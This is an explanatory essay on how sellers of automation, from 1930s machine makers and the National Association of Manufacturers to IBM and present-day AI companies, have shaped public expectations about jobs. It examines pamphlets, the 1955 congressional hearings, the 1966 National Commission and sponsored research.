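# How firms that sell automation shape public expectations of its social effects

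## Who sells automation and how they reach the public

Companies that sell automation, meaning machines or software that do work people did before, also publish a great deal about how it will affect jobs, wages and safety. Machine makers issued pamphlets about this in the 1930s, IBM gave Harvard a grant in 1964 for research on technology and society, and the largest AI companies now employ economists who report on how customers use their products. This material reaches legislators, journalists and people choosing a career, and the companies stand to gain or lose money depending on how they respond. It is hard to establish how much the material changes people's expectations, because the same readers also hear from unions, academics, film-makers and their own employers.

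An automation seller is a firm whose revenue comes from supplying machines or software that do work people used to do. Firms that only use automation have different reasons to speak about it. In May 2026 CTV News reported that the British bank Standard Chartered would cut thousands of jobs by 2030 as AI took over administrative roles. The same story quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissing talk that tied layoffs to AI as "just too lazy". Crediting AI with job cuts makes a bank look efficient to shareholders but creates a public-relations problem for a chip maker whose customers do it. Some companies both sell and use automation. Amazon, which sells AI services, cut 16,000 of its own jobs in January 2026 and told the press it was removing layers of management, Tech Brew reported.

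### What a seller can gain

Firms that sell automation have an obvious reason to reassure the public. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to fight a machine, and voters have less reason to tax or restrict it. By the summer of 2026, several heads of AI firms had stopped warning of mass unemployment. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, suggested that they may have realised it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy, or that they may have noticed the labour market had not collapsed as fast as they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported both explanations in *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal article.

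Warnings about job losses can also help firms sell automation, because a product that threatens half of all entry-level office jobs sounds powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that talk of an immensely powerful, even dangerous technology helps with fundraising by reinforcing the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, but also frightens consumers. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta, told the public to listen to economists about jobs and ignore chief executives, who have a "vested interest", according to Angelo's *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (2026). The warnings may also be sincere. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that he had wanted his warnings to give policymakers and businesses a better chance to adapt, and that lasting job loss remained possible.

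Axios linked firms' alarm about automation to the need to win investors, and CTV News linked their retreat from alarm to the same need, since OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares to the public. If both messages can serve a seller, an analyst who treats every statement as a sales pitch will always find a motive, so finding one is not evidence that self-interest shaped the message. That claim can be tested only when someone says beforehand which audience the firm needs at that moment and which message would suit it.

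Third, sellers gain from owning the measurements. Usage data are records of what customers do with a product, such as chatbot conversation logs. Lee (2026) notes in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* that firms keep much of this data to themselves and log it inconsistently. When a seller holds the best record of who uses AI for what, reporters and ministers have to quote it, and they adopt the seller's categories. Three of those categories are easy to confuse. Displacement is the loss of a job or of tasks to a machine. Augmentation is the use of a machine to help a worker do a task without replacing the worker. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Exposure alone is not a forecast because, as Lee puts it, capability does not imply adoption. The press quickly slips from one category to another. Angelo, for example,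 presented Anthropic's finding that its AI could in theory perform many legal and financial tasks as a sign that the job market might soon change as the chief executives had predicted.

### The instruments

- White papers are reports that a company publishes in its own name to inform or persuade policymakers, customers or the public.
- Data indices are series of figures that a company builds from its own records and updates at intervals.
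- University grants pay academics to study questions close to the sponsor's business, and the results appear under the university's name.
- Advisory councils bring in outside experts to comment on a company's plans, usually without any power to block them.
- Policy institutes draft proposals and brief officials, sometimes from inside the company and sometimes as separate bodies that it funds.
- Events put company staff on a platform with officials, scholars and reporters.
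- Advertising carries the message directly: Tech Brew (2026) reported that Meta spent about $6 million on television spots presenting AI data centres as a source of jobs.

The first three often involve sponsored research, meaning research that a firm with a commercial stake in the findings pays for, staffs or supplies with data. One organisation can use several instruments at once. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it need not disclose its donors. In August 2026 it had about $50 million for advertising, research, press work and public education, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

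### Five terms

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, questions and remedies stand out more than others. If a warehouse cannot fill its night shift, calling the problem a labour shortage suggests robots as the remedy, while calling it low pay suggests higher wages. In *The Future Is Rosie?*, Riek and Irani (2025) set out to refute five common defences of automation, including the labour-shortage argument and the claims that the automated jobs are undesirable and that "augmenting" will prevent displacement.

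Agenda-setting is influence over which questions people discuss, rather than what they conclude. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, writes that two-thirds of some 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018 came out in the last two years of that period, after the figure had spread worldwide. Many readers disputed the number, but they were still arguing about how many jobs would go, and spent less time on who would set the pace of work in the jobs that remained.

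The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than independent studies of the same question do. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) cite drug trials, tobacco research and reviews of sugar and obesity as established cases. For jobs, the equivalent would be robot makers' studies finding employment growth more often than independent studies of similar factories do. Without independent studies for comparison, a funding effect can only be suspected.

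Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the industry they govern. Suppose a law requires employers to report layoffs caused by AI, but lobbyists for the firms that sell AI get such layoffs defined so narrowly that hardly any count. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the idea of capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation. Dickinson expects firms such as Google and Facebook to shape technology-specific laws, and so concludes that legislatures should mostly refrain from passing them.

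Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, meant to inform decisions about it. For instance, before a government subsidises driverless lorries, assessors might estimate how many drivers would lose work and in which towns. Audétat reports that researchers in the field have objected that studying the social impact of a technology that may never work lends it credibility and takes effort away from more immediate problems.

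### Statements about the future as causes

That objection comes from the sociology of expectations, which holds that public statements about a technology's future attract money, allies and rules, and so help bring that future about. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the approach as a shift from trying to see the future to studying what a forecast does now for the people who make it and hear it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, described the central mechanism, by which promises turn into requirements. A promise first wins a young field attention and protected funding. The field must then show some result, though not necessarily the promised one, to win another round. The standard example of success is Moore's Law, the prediction by Intel's cofounder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. MIT Technology Review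 observed that the prediction had merged with the pace chip makers set themselves to keep up with it. Something similar could happen with work. If enough people believe that software will soon do routine bookkeeping, students avoid accountancy, firms stop hiring trainees and investors back the software, and each decision makes the forecast a little more accurate.

The theory has limits as a guide to corporate influence. Many promises draw investment and still fail, as Brown and Michael stress in their study of animal-to-human transplants. Researchers using the theory have also mostly studied investors, officials and engineers, with less attention to the wider public. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett 2026) compared 2024 essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and found the same rhetorical moves in both, including real concessions about risk within an optimistic story and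 an implication that the author's firm is indispensable. Barkett concedes that close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

### Five routes of influence

A sponsor can influence a debate in at least five ways without lying. Most of the documented cases below come from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who write mainly about social media, so they are hypotheses to test when applied to automation.

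A sponsor can influence what the public learns by choosing which questions to fund, without interfering with the results. Coca-Cola funded research on sedentary living and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer. The research was real, but it drew attention away from the sponsors' products. An automation seller could likewise fund studies of how much time a tool saves but none of what employers do with that time. Researchers could detect this by comparing the topics a firm funds with those independent researchers choose, and looking for grant terms or internal instructions that explain the gap. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports such a gap in AI safety, where corporate research leans towards pre-release testing and gives less attention to problems such as bias once models are in use. It attributes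 the skew to the profit motive, but developers also have the easiest access to unreleased models, which alone could produce the same pattern. If a firm let academics set their own questions through open calls and funded projects on layoffs and pay as a result, that would be evidence against this kind of influence.

Sellers' control of data matters more with AI than it did with earlier machines. Outsiders can count industrial robots and sort them by function, as Lee notes, but one AI system may write code in one office and answer complaints in the next. Signs that a seller is using this control to shape expectations are refused data requests, contracts that forbid certain analyses, and usage figures that differ from payroll or survey data in the seller's favour. A refusal alone proves little, since a firm may withhold people's conversations to protect their privacy. Bad data doesn't prove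 intent either. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for a dataset, and discovered only after several papers that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that Facebook intended this. The strongest evidence that a seller isn't using its data this way would be a release full enough for critics to rerun its analysis and get the same answer.

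Of the ways firms shape expectations, choosing what to publish is the hardest to observe, because outsiders cannot see what was withheld. Staff often sign non-disclosure agreements, so their silence is little evidence either way. Leaked drafts would be evidence that a firm withholds findings, as would far more studies begun than published. If a firm publicly registered its planned studies and later published all of them, including those with unwelcome results, that would be evidence against withholding. It would not be conclusive, because the firm could have examined its data privately before registering.

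Selection can also happen inside a published study, through the standard of proof it applies. In research on the 2020 US election, leaving Meta's platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The raw p-value was 0.015, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 times in 1,000. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the study reported no significant effect. Elsewhere, Meta had accepted a cut-off of 0.1 for benefits to well-being. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see this as a double standard. But correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so their complaint holds only if the studies of benefits also tested many outcomes and skipped the correction.

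Promoting favourable findings leaves spending records. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements, some of them about keeping jobs "here at home", to collect much of its list of 500,000 supporters. The evidence is weaker in academic work. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded AI papers receive more citations and are more insular in what they cite, but well-funded teams may simply do more useful work. A proper test would compare favourable and unfavourable findings of similar quality to see whether the favourable ones spread further once a sponsor promotes them. Some findings also spread without a sponsor, which counts against this explanation. The 47% estimate, for example, came from a university. A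 2014 Pew Research Center survey of experts, which found opinion more balanced, had almost no media impact, which Audétat attributes to its lack of a striking figure.

Hiring or funding experts works even if none of them changes their mind, because a company can pick scholars whose methods already tend to give favorable results, without trying to influence them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection, and describe how drug makers promoted heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe. Comparing a scholar's views before and after a grant would therefore miss the effect. A test has to compare what recipients wrote before they were funded with what equally qualified people who received no money had written. If sponsors kept funding known critics, that would be evidence against selection. Poor disclosure makes the test difficult. Meta's research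 blog names more than a thousand recipients of its awards, while a search found only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledging its money. These figures suggest under-reporting but don't measure it, because one counts people and the other counts papers.

### When an interested source is right

A seller's motive is a reason to check its claims, but it does not determine whether they are true. Sellers see their products earlier and in more detail than anyone else. In the late 1970s Exxon's own researchers predicted global temperatures very accurately, though the company's interests shaped what it disclosed. Estimates from disinterested authors can also differ widely. Audétat contrasts Oxford's 47% with a 2018 report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that put 9% of US jobs at risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues allow that Meta's published findings about the benefits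 of Facebook "may well be true", but object that Meta has not published the full set. They do not want to separate companies and universities completely, because academics who work with a company can get data they otherwise could not.

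## Industry pamphlets and testimony on automation and jobs, 1930s to 1966

American machine makers had to answer the charge of causing unemployment long before anyone spoke of automation. In 1933 about a quarter of the country's workers had no job, and many people blamed machinery. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney held science and invention responsible for the country's unemployment. Senator Champ Clark thought the government should tax machines, and a New York building contractor wanted a law limiting them to forty hours a week. The National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby, reprinted all three opinions in *Calling all jobs* (1955) as examples of unfounded complaint.

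Amy Sue Bix's *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000) traces the debate over whether machines destroy jobs from 1929 to 1981. The Machinery and Allied Products Institute, a trade group of industrial equipment makers, was among those who answered the critics of machines in the 1930s. It used an argument that economists had known for a century. A machine lowers production costs, competition turns the lower costs into lower prices, and customers either buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else. In both cases some firm needs more workers. The argument depends on people having money to spend and firms being willing to expand, and neither was true in 1933.

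The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) was still making the case in a 1954 pamphlet. NAM's members included many companies that bought machines as well as companies that made them, but the sellers' influence shows in the pamphlet's reading list. It includes *Your Life in the Machine Age*, which the machine-tool firm DoAll published in 1946, and a 1954 booklet on technology and employment from the Council for Technological Advancement, an affiliate of the Machinery and Allied Products Institute.

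### Frankenstein or Eli Whitney

NAM opened the pamphlet with a choice between Frankenstein, whose creature turned on its maker, and Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, whom NAM credited with the interchangeable parts that made mass production possible. People know both stories, NAM wrote, but they find fancy more intriguing than fact, so they see a machine doing the work of 100 men and assume that 100 men will never work again. They then ask whether machines will some day "destroy us altogether".

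This is framing in the sense defined earlier. Few workers in 1954 were asking whether machines would destroy humanity, and that question is easy to answer. NAM did print the concern they had, in the voice of an imaginary worker who dislikes automation: "It's going to throw guys like me out of work". But it answered with national totals covering a hundred years, which don't show whether a worker in a particular plant would lose his job.

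Under the heading "The Frankenstein Complex", NAM then listed past fears. Penmen in Paris rioted against printing, a crowd in Danzig drowned the inventor of a loom in 1661, and knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed power looms. Handbills in 1832 warned that the railway would turn Philadelphia into a suburb of New York. The list continued with Karl Marx and the senators of the 1930s, and ended with the imaginary worker, whom NAM presented as the latest in a line of people who had panicked for nothing.

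The Nottinghamshire entry is wrong in a way that helps the argument. The knitters there mostly broke stocking frames, which their trade had used for about two centuries, in a dispute with employers who were using them to make shoddy goods at low pay. They objected to what particular owners were doing with the machines and had no general fear of machines, so their complaint doesn't fit a history of technophobia.

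Whitney was also an odd hero for NAM to choose. His cotton gin created work, as NAM's theory predicts, by making cotton profitable across much of the South, and the enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. NAM nevertheless wrote that slavery was already "going out of fashion" when the Bastille fell in 1789. The gin shows that a machine can raise the demand for labour and leave the people who do that labour far worse off.

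NAM also chose its sources carefully. It quoted Philip Murray, the late president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, who had said in 1951 that he knew of no instance in which a great technological gain had thrown Americans out of work. But in 1940, while leading the steelworkers' organising drive, Murray had told Congress that new rolling mills were displacing steelworkers by the tens of thousands. NAM cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener for the origin of the word "cybernetics" and put his 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, on its reading list, but did not mention his forecast in the book that automatic machines would bring unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. Anyone who read the book would have found the forecast, so NAM cannot have been trying hard to suppress it.

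NAM conceded in the pamphlet that "Machines do destroy jobs", and it listed moving workers to where the jobs were, to "dry up temporary pools of unemployment", as one of industry's responsibilities. It gave far more space to schools, which it wanted to teach more electrical, mathematical and mechanical science, and it asked businessmen to help pay for them. The pamphlet did not mention severance pay or how fast firms installed machines. It ended by promising readers that "Just going along for the ride" would be the biggest thrill on earth, which cast workers as passengers.

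### What the totals leave out

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) based its conclusion that "Jobs increase faster than population" on growth between 1850 and 1953. The population grew sevenfold in that period, from 23 million to 161 million, while the number of workers grew about ninefold, from 7.5 million to 67 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the second number matches the whole labour force of 1953, including soldiers and people looking for work, rather than the number of jobs. About 61 million civilians had jobs that year, which is still eight times 7.5 million, so the difference matters little here. The choice of years matters more. Comparing 1850 with 1953 leaves out every slump in between, including the one that prompted the senators' complaints, so it would not show that a steelworker was laid off in 1931 and rehired in 1941. The comparison also ends in a year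 of very low unemployment.

NAM added that jobs "multiply faster than machines" but gave no count of machines. The closest figure in the pamphlet is the share of work done with mechanical power, which NAM put at 6% in 1850 and 94% in 1953. That share rose about sixteenfold, while the number of workers rose ninefold.

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) used the motor vehicle as its example of how inventions create jobs. Between 1920 and 1930, the number of chauffeurs, the census term for commercial drivers of cars and trucks, rose by 887,000, while the number of teamsters and draymen, who drove horses, fell by 309,000. The net gain of 578,000 jobs would be the same whether all 309,000 became truck drivers or none did, so the figures don't show what happened to the displaced workers, which a teamster in 1920 would have wanted to know. NAM also wrote that buggy-whip makers "groused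 until they found new and better jobs", but gave no figures on how many did.

Totals also don't show that the optimistic argument holds only if output grows enough to make up for the labour that machines save. NAM presented power plants as a success, reporting that they were generating five times as much electricity as twenty years earlier with 15% more workers. Each unit therefore took 1.15 ÷ 5, or 23%, of the labour it had taken before. If demand had only quadrupled, the plants would have needed 0.23 × 4, or 92%, of their old workforce, a cut of 8%.

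Demand for some products did grow enough. NAM's best example was the refrigerator. Factories sold 5,000 at $550 each in 1921 and 6.2 million at an average of $258 in 1950, raising sales from under $3 million to about $1.6 billion. But NAM also repeated a claim by the head of Multra, which was selling a new machine tool, that the tool made each worker ten to twenty times as productive. A factory that bought it would have to sell at least ten times as much to keep everyone on that job. NAM presented the claim under the heading "The sky's the limit" without mentioning how much sales would have to grow.

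In coal mining, demand did not save the jobs. Mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, the year of the pamphlet's foreword, according to the chairman's introduction to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Coal was also losing customers to oil and gas, so machines were only part of the cause. The chairman nonetheless called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope" with plant and mine closures. National employment can rise every year while a region loses nearly half the jobs in its main industry.

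### Testing a claim: the telephone operators

One of NAM's claims is specific enough to check. It wrote that dial service was spreading across the United States, yet the country had "more telephone operators than ever before". Dial telephones let callers reach other local numbers without an operator, so the example seemed to refute workers' fears about automation.

NAM's 1954 claim about telephone operators was very likely true. The census counted about 250,000 operators in 1930 and well over 300,000 in 1950. Americans were making many more calls, long-distance calls still went through operators, and large offices had their own switchboards. By about 2020, the Labor Department counted roughly 5,000 telephone operators, plus some tens of thousands of people on office and answering-service switchboards. This decline doesn't refute NAM's claim, because it came long after 1954, and direct long-distance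 dialling, computers and mobile phones all contributed to it. It shows only that a count taken midway through a slow change is a poor guide to the eventual outcome.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took nearly a century to automate switching. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross say the delay arose because the company had organized almost everything else it did around its operators. Automatic exchanges were also profitable only in larger markets, so they spread as the equipment improved or as service areas grew. Throughout the transition, therefore, AT&T had dial service in some cities while it was still hiring women to connect calls in others.

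A national count adds these cities together. If one of ten cities with 1,000 operators each switches to dial and loses 700 of them, while traffic growth leads each of the other nine to hire 100 more, the total rises from 10,000 to 10,200. An industry pamphlet can then report more operators than ever, even though 700 women in one city have lost their jobs to a machine.

Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the American telephone network, at different times in different places. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, have since used these differences in timing to measure the effects. They compared young women who came of working age in a city before its first exchange went over to dial with those who came of age there afterwards. They also followed women who were already operators from one census to the next, using genealogical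 records to keep track of those who changed their surnames when they married. They compared each operator with working women matched on age, race, birthplace, marital status, children and neighbourhood.

*Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a brief on the same research, reports that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell quickly and permanently, by 50% to 80%, after a city switched to dial. Later groups of young women found work at about the same rate as before, as secretarial and other clerical jobs and lower-skilled service jobs grew, some of them in new lines of work. NAM was right on this point, even for an occupation that was losing most of its jobs in each place that automated.

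Feigenbaum and Gross found, however, that a decade later the women who had already been switchboard operators were more likely than the comparison women to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work. The new jobs went mainly to other people, so "new and better jobs", the phrase NAM used for the whip makers, fits the next generation of typists better than it fits the operators.

NAM could not have run this test in 1954, because the government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years and nobody then could link millions of them. But NAM could have asked the telephone companies or the telephone workers' union, the Communications Workers of America. Congress asked both in 1955. The result may not apply to other trades. Operators were young, many would have left when they married anyway, and office work was expanding around them, while a fifty-year-old coal miner in West Virginia had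 worse prospects.

### The congressional inquiries of 1955 and 1960

In October 1955 a subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings, the first Congress had devoted to automation. When the Joint Committee on the Economic Report published the hearings, it noted that magazines had already been asking for some time whether automation was a "blessing" or a "curse." The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) was replying to alarm that had come largely from the press, and it quoted the headlines with some exasperation.

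*Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the findings of a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, lists 27 witnesses. Thirteen were company executives, including at least four makers of industrial machinery, and a fourteenth was John Diebold, a consultant who advised companies on automation. The rest were six union representatives, three government officials and four academics or other experts. Displaced workers were represented only through unions.

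Many of the participants had ties to NAM's pamphlet. Marshall Munce of the York Corporation testified as chairman of NAM's industrial problems committee. Diebold, Vannevar Bush of the Carnegie Institution and D. J. Davis of Ford, all of whom NAM had quoted or put on its reading list, also testified. So did Ralph Cross, whose company was building the football-field-long machine tool that NAM had described. O'Mahoney, whom NAM had ridiculed, sat on the subcommittee.

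Industry's themes appeared in the subcommittee's findings. The subcommittee wrote that "Not a single witness raised a voice in opposition to automation", and added that this was true of the unions as well. It argued, much as NAM had, that television manufacturing supported "countless" repairmen in every town, and neither gave a figure. The nine days of hearings were called because people feared that there would be too few jobs, but the subcommittee was most disturbed by a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labour.

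Industry did not set this agenda alone. The witnesses were nearly unanimous on the shortage, and they included union leaders and officials. The Cold War made the subject urgent, and the subcommittee had heard that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States. Industry's testimony probably deserves little separate credit for a conclusion that a good part of Washington was reaching anyway.

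On other points the subcommittee disagreed with the reassurance it had heard. Witnesses "vied with each other" to name the earliest example of automation, a favourite way of arguing that there was nothing new to fear, and NAM had traced the idea back to an old flour mill. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report answered that it was "clearly wrong" to dismiss automation as a mere extension of mechanisation. It warned against assuming that new industries would grow enough to absorb the workers let go by older ones. It listed places already affected, such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, a railway town where the change to diesel engines had left lasting unemployment. It complained that some builders of labour-saving machines seemed unaware of how their work affected the economy.

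The subcommittee and NAM differed most sharply over who should pay for displacement and retraining. The subcommittee recommended that industry treat these costs as a charge against the savings from automation, whereas NAM had accepted a general responsibility without putting a figure on it. But the recommendation had no legal force, and the subcommittee proposed no major economic legislation because it held that the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to the right goal. Business could easily accept this result, which also suited a year of high employment, when few voters were pressing for anything stronger.

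The subcommittee promised to keep the subject under review. In 1960 its parent committee, by then renamed the Joint Economic Committee, published another collection of papers, *New Views on Automation*. The country had since been through the recession of 1957 and 1958, and the mood had changed.

### A machine maker raises the alarm

John I. Snyder Jr., one of the 1955 witnesses, became the best-known figure in American business warning about job losses from automation. He ran U.S. Industries, which made and sold automated machinery. In 1963 he told a Senate subcommittee that automation was a major factor in eliminating more than 40,000 jobs a week.

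He also attacked the arguments his own industry relied on. He argued that building and maintaining the machines would not create enough jobs for the displaced workers, because a customer who needed as many people as before would have no reason to buy a machine. This is a good objection to one common reassurance, and it still comes up. It does not answer the older argument that machines lower prices and customers spend the savings in other industries, which creates jobs there.

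Snyder's figure of 40,000 a week was much weaker than his argument. In February 1965, the Detroit Free Press article *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* (Robinson, 1965) named him among several authorities who had no reliable figures to support their claims. His figure comes to about 2.1 million a year, which can be compared with the other numbers Robinson reported.

| Figure in circulation by 1965 | Per week | Per year |
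|---|---|---|
| Snyder: jobs lost to automation | 40,000 | 2.1 million |
| All jobs that disappear, from any cause | 29,000 to 38,000 | 1.5 to 2 million |
| All jobs created | 48,000 to 67,000 | 2.5 to 3.5 million |
| Labor Department: jobs lost in manufacturing, average for 1950 to 1960 | 3,600 | 187,000 |

Snyder's figure is slightly above the top of the range for all jobs lost in a year. Robinson's examples of the causes include bankruptcies, worn-out factories and people changing their brand of breakfast cereal. Another calculation gives nearly the same result. Output per hour was rising by about 3% a year and some 68 million civilians had jobs in 1963, so about two million jobs would have disappeared each year if the economy had sold no more than the year before. Snyder may have had either figure in mind, or some other. Neither measures automation, and both leave out the jobs created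 in the meantime. His claim is therefore as one-sided as NAM's, which gave only the net gain and left out the people who lost their jobs.

The optimists had little better evidence. Robinson found that Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, had no meaningful statistics to support his belief that automation created more jobs than it destroyed, and Wirtz himself called the statement "barely rational". A vice president of General Electric, which then sold computers, estimated that the computer industry employed a million people, counting sales and service. The sociologist Daniel Bell summed up the state of knowledge as "Nobody knows a damn thing about it".

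Beside Robinson's article, the newspaper ran a report on the car makers by Tom Kleene under the headline "Auto Jobs Rival Record '55". By Kleene's figures, General Motors employed 4,000 fewer people in 1964 than in the record year of 1955, Ford 8,600 fewer and Chrysler 61,000 fewer. The combined loss was more than 70,000 jobs, or almost 9%. The companies' explanations, which included the loss of defence contracts and overstaffing at Chrysler in 1955, may well be right. Even so, the headline was a generous and selective summary of the figures.

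Snyder backed his warnings with some of his company's money. In the early 1960s U.S. Industries and the International Association of Machinists, whose members stood to lose work to automated machines, set up the American Foundation on Automation and Employment to study displacement and ways of easing it. Snyder led the foundation with Albert J. Hayes, the Machinists' president, and the company paid into it for each automated machine it sold or leased. The foundation applied the principle that the 1955 subcommittee had recommended, that the savings from a machine should help pay for the harm it does, by collecting the money from the seller.

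Snyder's warnings may also have served his company. U.S. Industries made teaching machines, so a national retraining effort could bring it customers, and good relations with the Machinists would help it place equipment in unionised plants. But Snyder was telling Congress that his own products put people out of work while Congress was considering how to respond. The company also paid a levy on its own sales, which he could have avoided if he had only wanted publicity. Warnings from the heads of AI companies today raise the same doubt about motive, and few have come with a similar levy.

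Alarm like Snyder's, which he had expressed in a memorable number, helped bring about an official inquiry. Senators introduced three proposals between July 1963 and March 1964, the last of them a bill for a national commission on automation. A U.S. Senate subcommittee had heard some 26 witnesses in this area before it took up that bill, and President Johnson signed the resulting law in August 1964. The inquiry's chairman later wrote that the concern perhaps "most responsible" for it was the belief that technology was a major source of unemployment. He traced that belief to persistently high unemployment since 1954.

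### The Commission of 1966

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had fourteen members, several of whom had been arguing about automation for a decade. Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers, Walter Reuther of the car workers and Snyder had all testified in 1955. Hayes of the Machinists was also a member, so both leaders of the automation foundation had seats. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments and Philip Sporn, who had run a large electricity company. Whitney Young led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The other members included Bell and the economist Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth. Howard Bowen, another economist, was the chairman.

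Congress gave the Commission $800,000 and one year to do its work. IBM gave Harvard's programme on technology and society $5 million over ten years. Robinson mentioned this grant alongside the Commission but did not name the donor.

Snyder died in April 1965, three months after the first meetings. In July the President appointed Thomas J. Watson Jr., the head of IBM, to Snyder's seat. Both men sold automation, but Snyder had warned of mass displacement, while Watson's company had strong reason to want the public calm about computers.

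When the Commission reported in February 1966, it rejected the view that had led to its creation. Technology "eliminates jobs, not work", it concluded. It attributed high unemployment to demand that had grown too slowly to employ a growing labour force whose output per hour was rising, a problem the government could correct with its budget. Workers with little schooling suffered most, it said, because employers hired them last and many people were looking for work. Recent events seemed to support these conclusions, as unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% after the tax cuts of 1964 with the machines still in place.

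The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reached a diagnosis that suited industry well, but its recommendations went far beyond the better schools that NAM had asked for in 1954. It called on the government to act as employer of last resort for people who could not find work, guarantee families a minimum income, and provide permanent help for families who moved away from declining areas. Bowen described the harm in an introduction that he wrote at the members' request and that was not an official part of the report. There were 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War, he wrote, and farm machinery had pushed Black workers off the land and into cities just as the factory jobs open to them were disappearing. He also wrote that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technological advance. Reuther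 and Hayes signed the report along with Watson.

The change from Snyder to Watson is weak evidence that a seller shaped the outcome, because it affected only one of fourteen seats. Three union presidents also agreed to the report in general terms, Solow and Bowen could judge the economics for themselves, and falling unemployment was making the alarmist case harder to defend each month. Stronger evidence would be a draft from before July 1965 that took Snyder's side, or minutes showing that Watson persuaded the others to abandon it.

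Watson recognised his conflict of interest. According to the acknowledgements, he took part in the discussions but "dissociated himself from any recommendations involving computers because IBM manufactures and sells them". This was unusually candid for its time. The conflict was a practical one, because the Commission was proposing a national computerised system to match people with jobs, and the government would have to buy the computers from some company.

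It also covered only recommendations that might lead to the sale of computers, not the finding that automation was no major cause of unemployment. That finding was worth more to IBM than any single contract, because it weakened the case for taxing computers or slowing their spread. Watson's name appears under the letter that presents it to the President and Congress. The acknowledgements mention no similar step by Haggerty, whose company made transistors and circuits for computers.

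## IBM's grant to Harvard and other sponsored assessments, 1964 to the 1980s

In June 1964, while Congress was still considering a commission on automation, Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM and Nathan Pusey, the president of Harvard, announced that IBM would give Harvard $5 million over ten years, roughly $50 million in today's money, to study the social effects of technological change. The grant was more than six times the budget Congress gave its Commission, which covered much the same subject. Watson later stood aside from the Commission's recommendations on computers. He had no such decisions to withdraw from at Harvard, because professors would run the study, but IBM was paying for it.

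### Calming fears of the "giant brain"

IBM had been trying to reassure the public about computers since the early 1950s, according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2010). In 1949 the consultant Edmund Berkeley had called computers "giant brains" in the title of the first popular book about them, and magazines took up the comparison. Time asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman. A few years later Collier's asked whether a mechanical brain could replace the reader, and Fortune predicted that "office robots" would "eliminate the human element".

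Ensmenger explains IBM's help with the 1957 film *Desk Set* as part of this effort. Spencer Tracy plays an engineer who installs a computer in a television network's reference library, and Katharine Hepburn plays the head librarian, who expects it to replace her staff. In the end the librarians keep their jobs, and the only dismissal notices come from a payroll computer that sends them to the whole company by mistake.

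In 1962 a group of IBM scientists and engineers tried a more open approach, asking Columbia University to add a seminar on technology and social change to the monthly seminars it ran for professors and outsiders. *Imagining the future through revisiting the past* (Shanley, 2021) traces the seminar's origins through university archives. One participant recalled that the group hoped to get the people who built computer systems talking to social scientists. Members chose the first year's topics by questionnaire, and Columbia's press published the proceedings. Harvey Brooks, Harvard's dean of engineering, told the seminar that neither natural nor political scientists knew how to judge what a new technology would do, and that the only method he had found was arguing.

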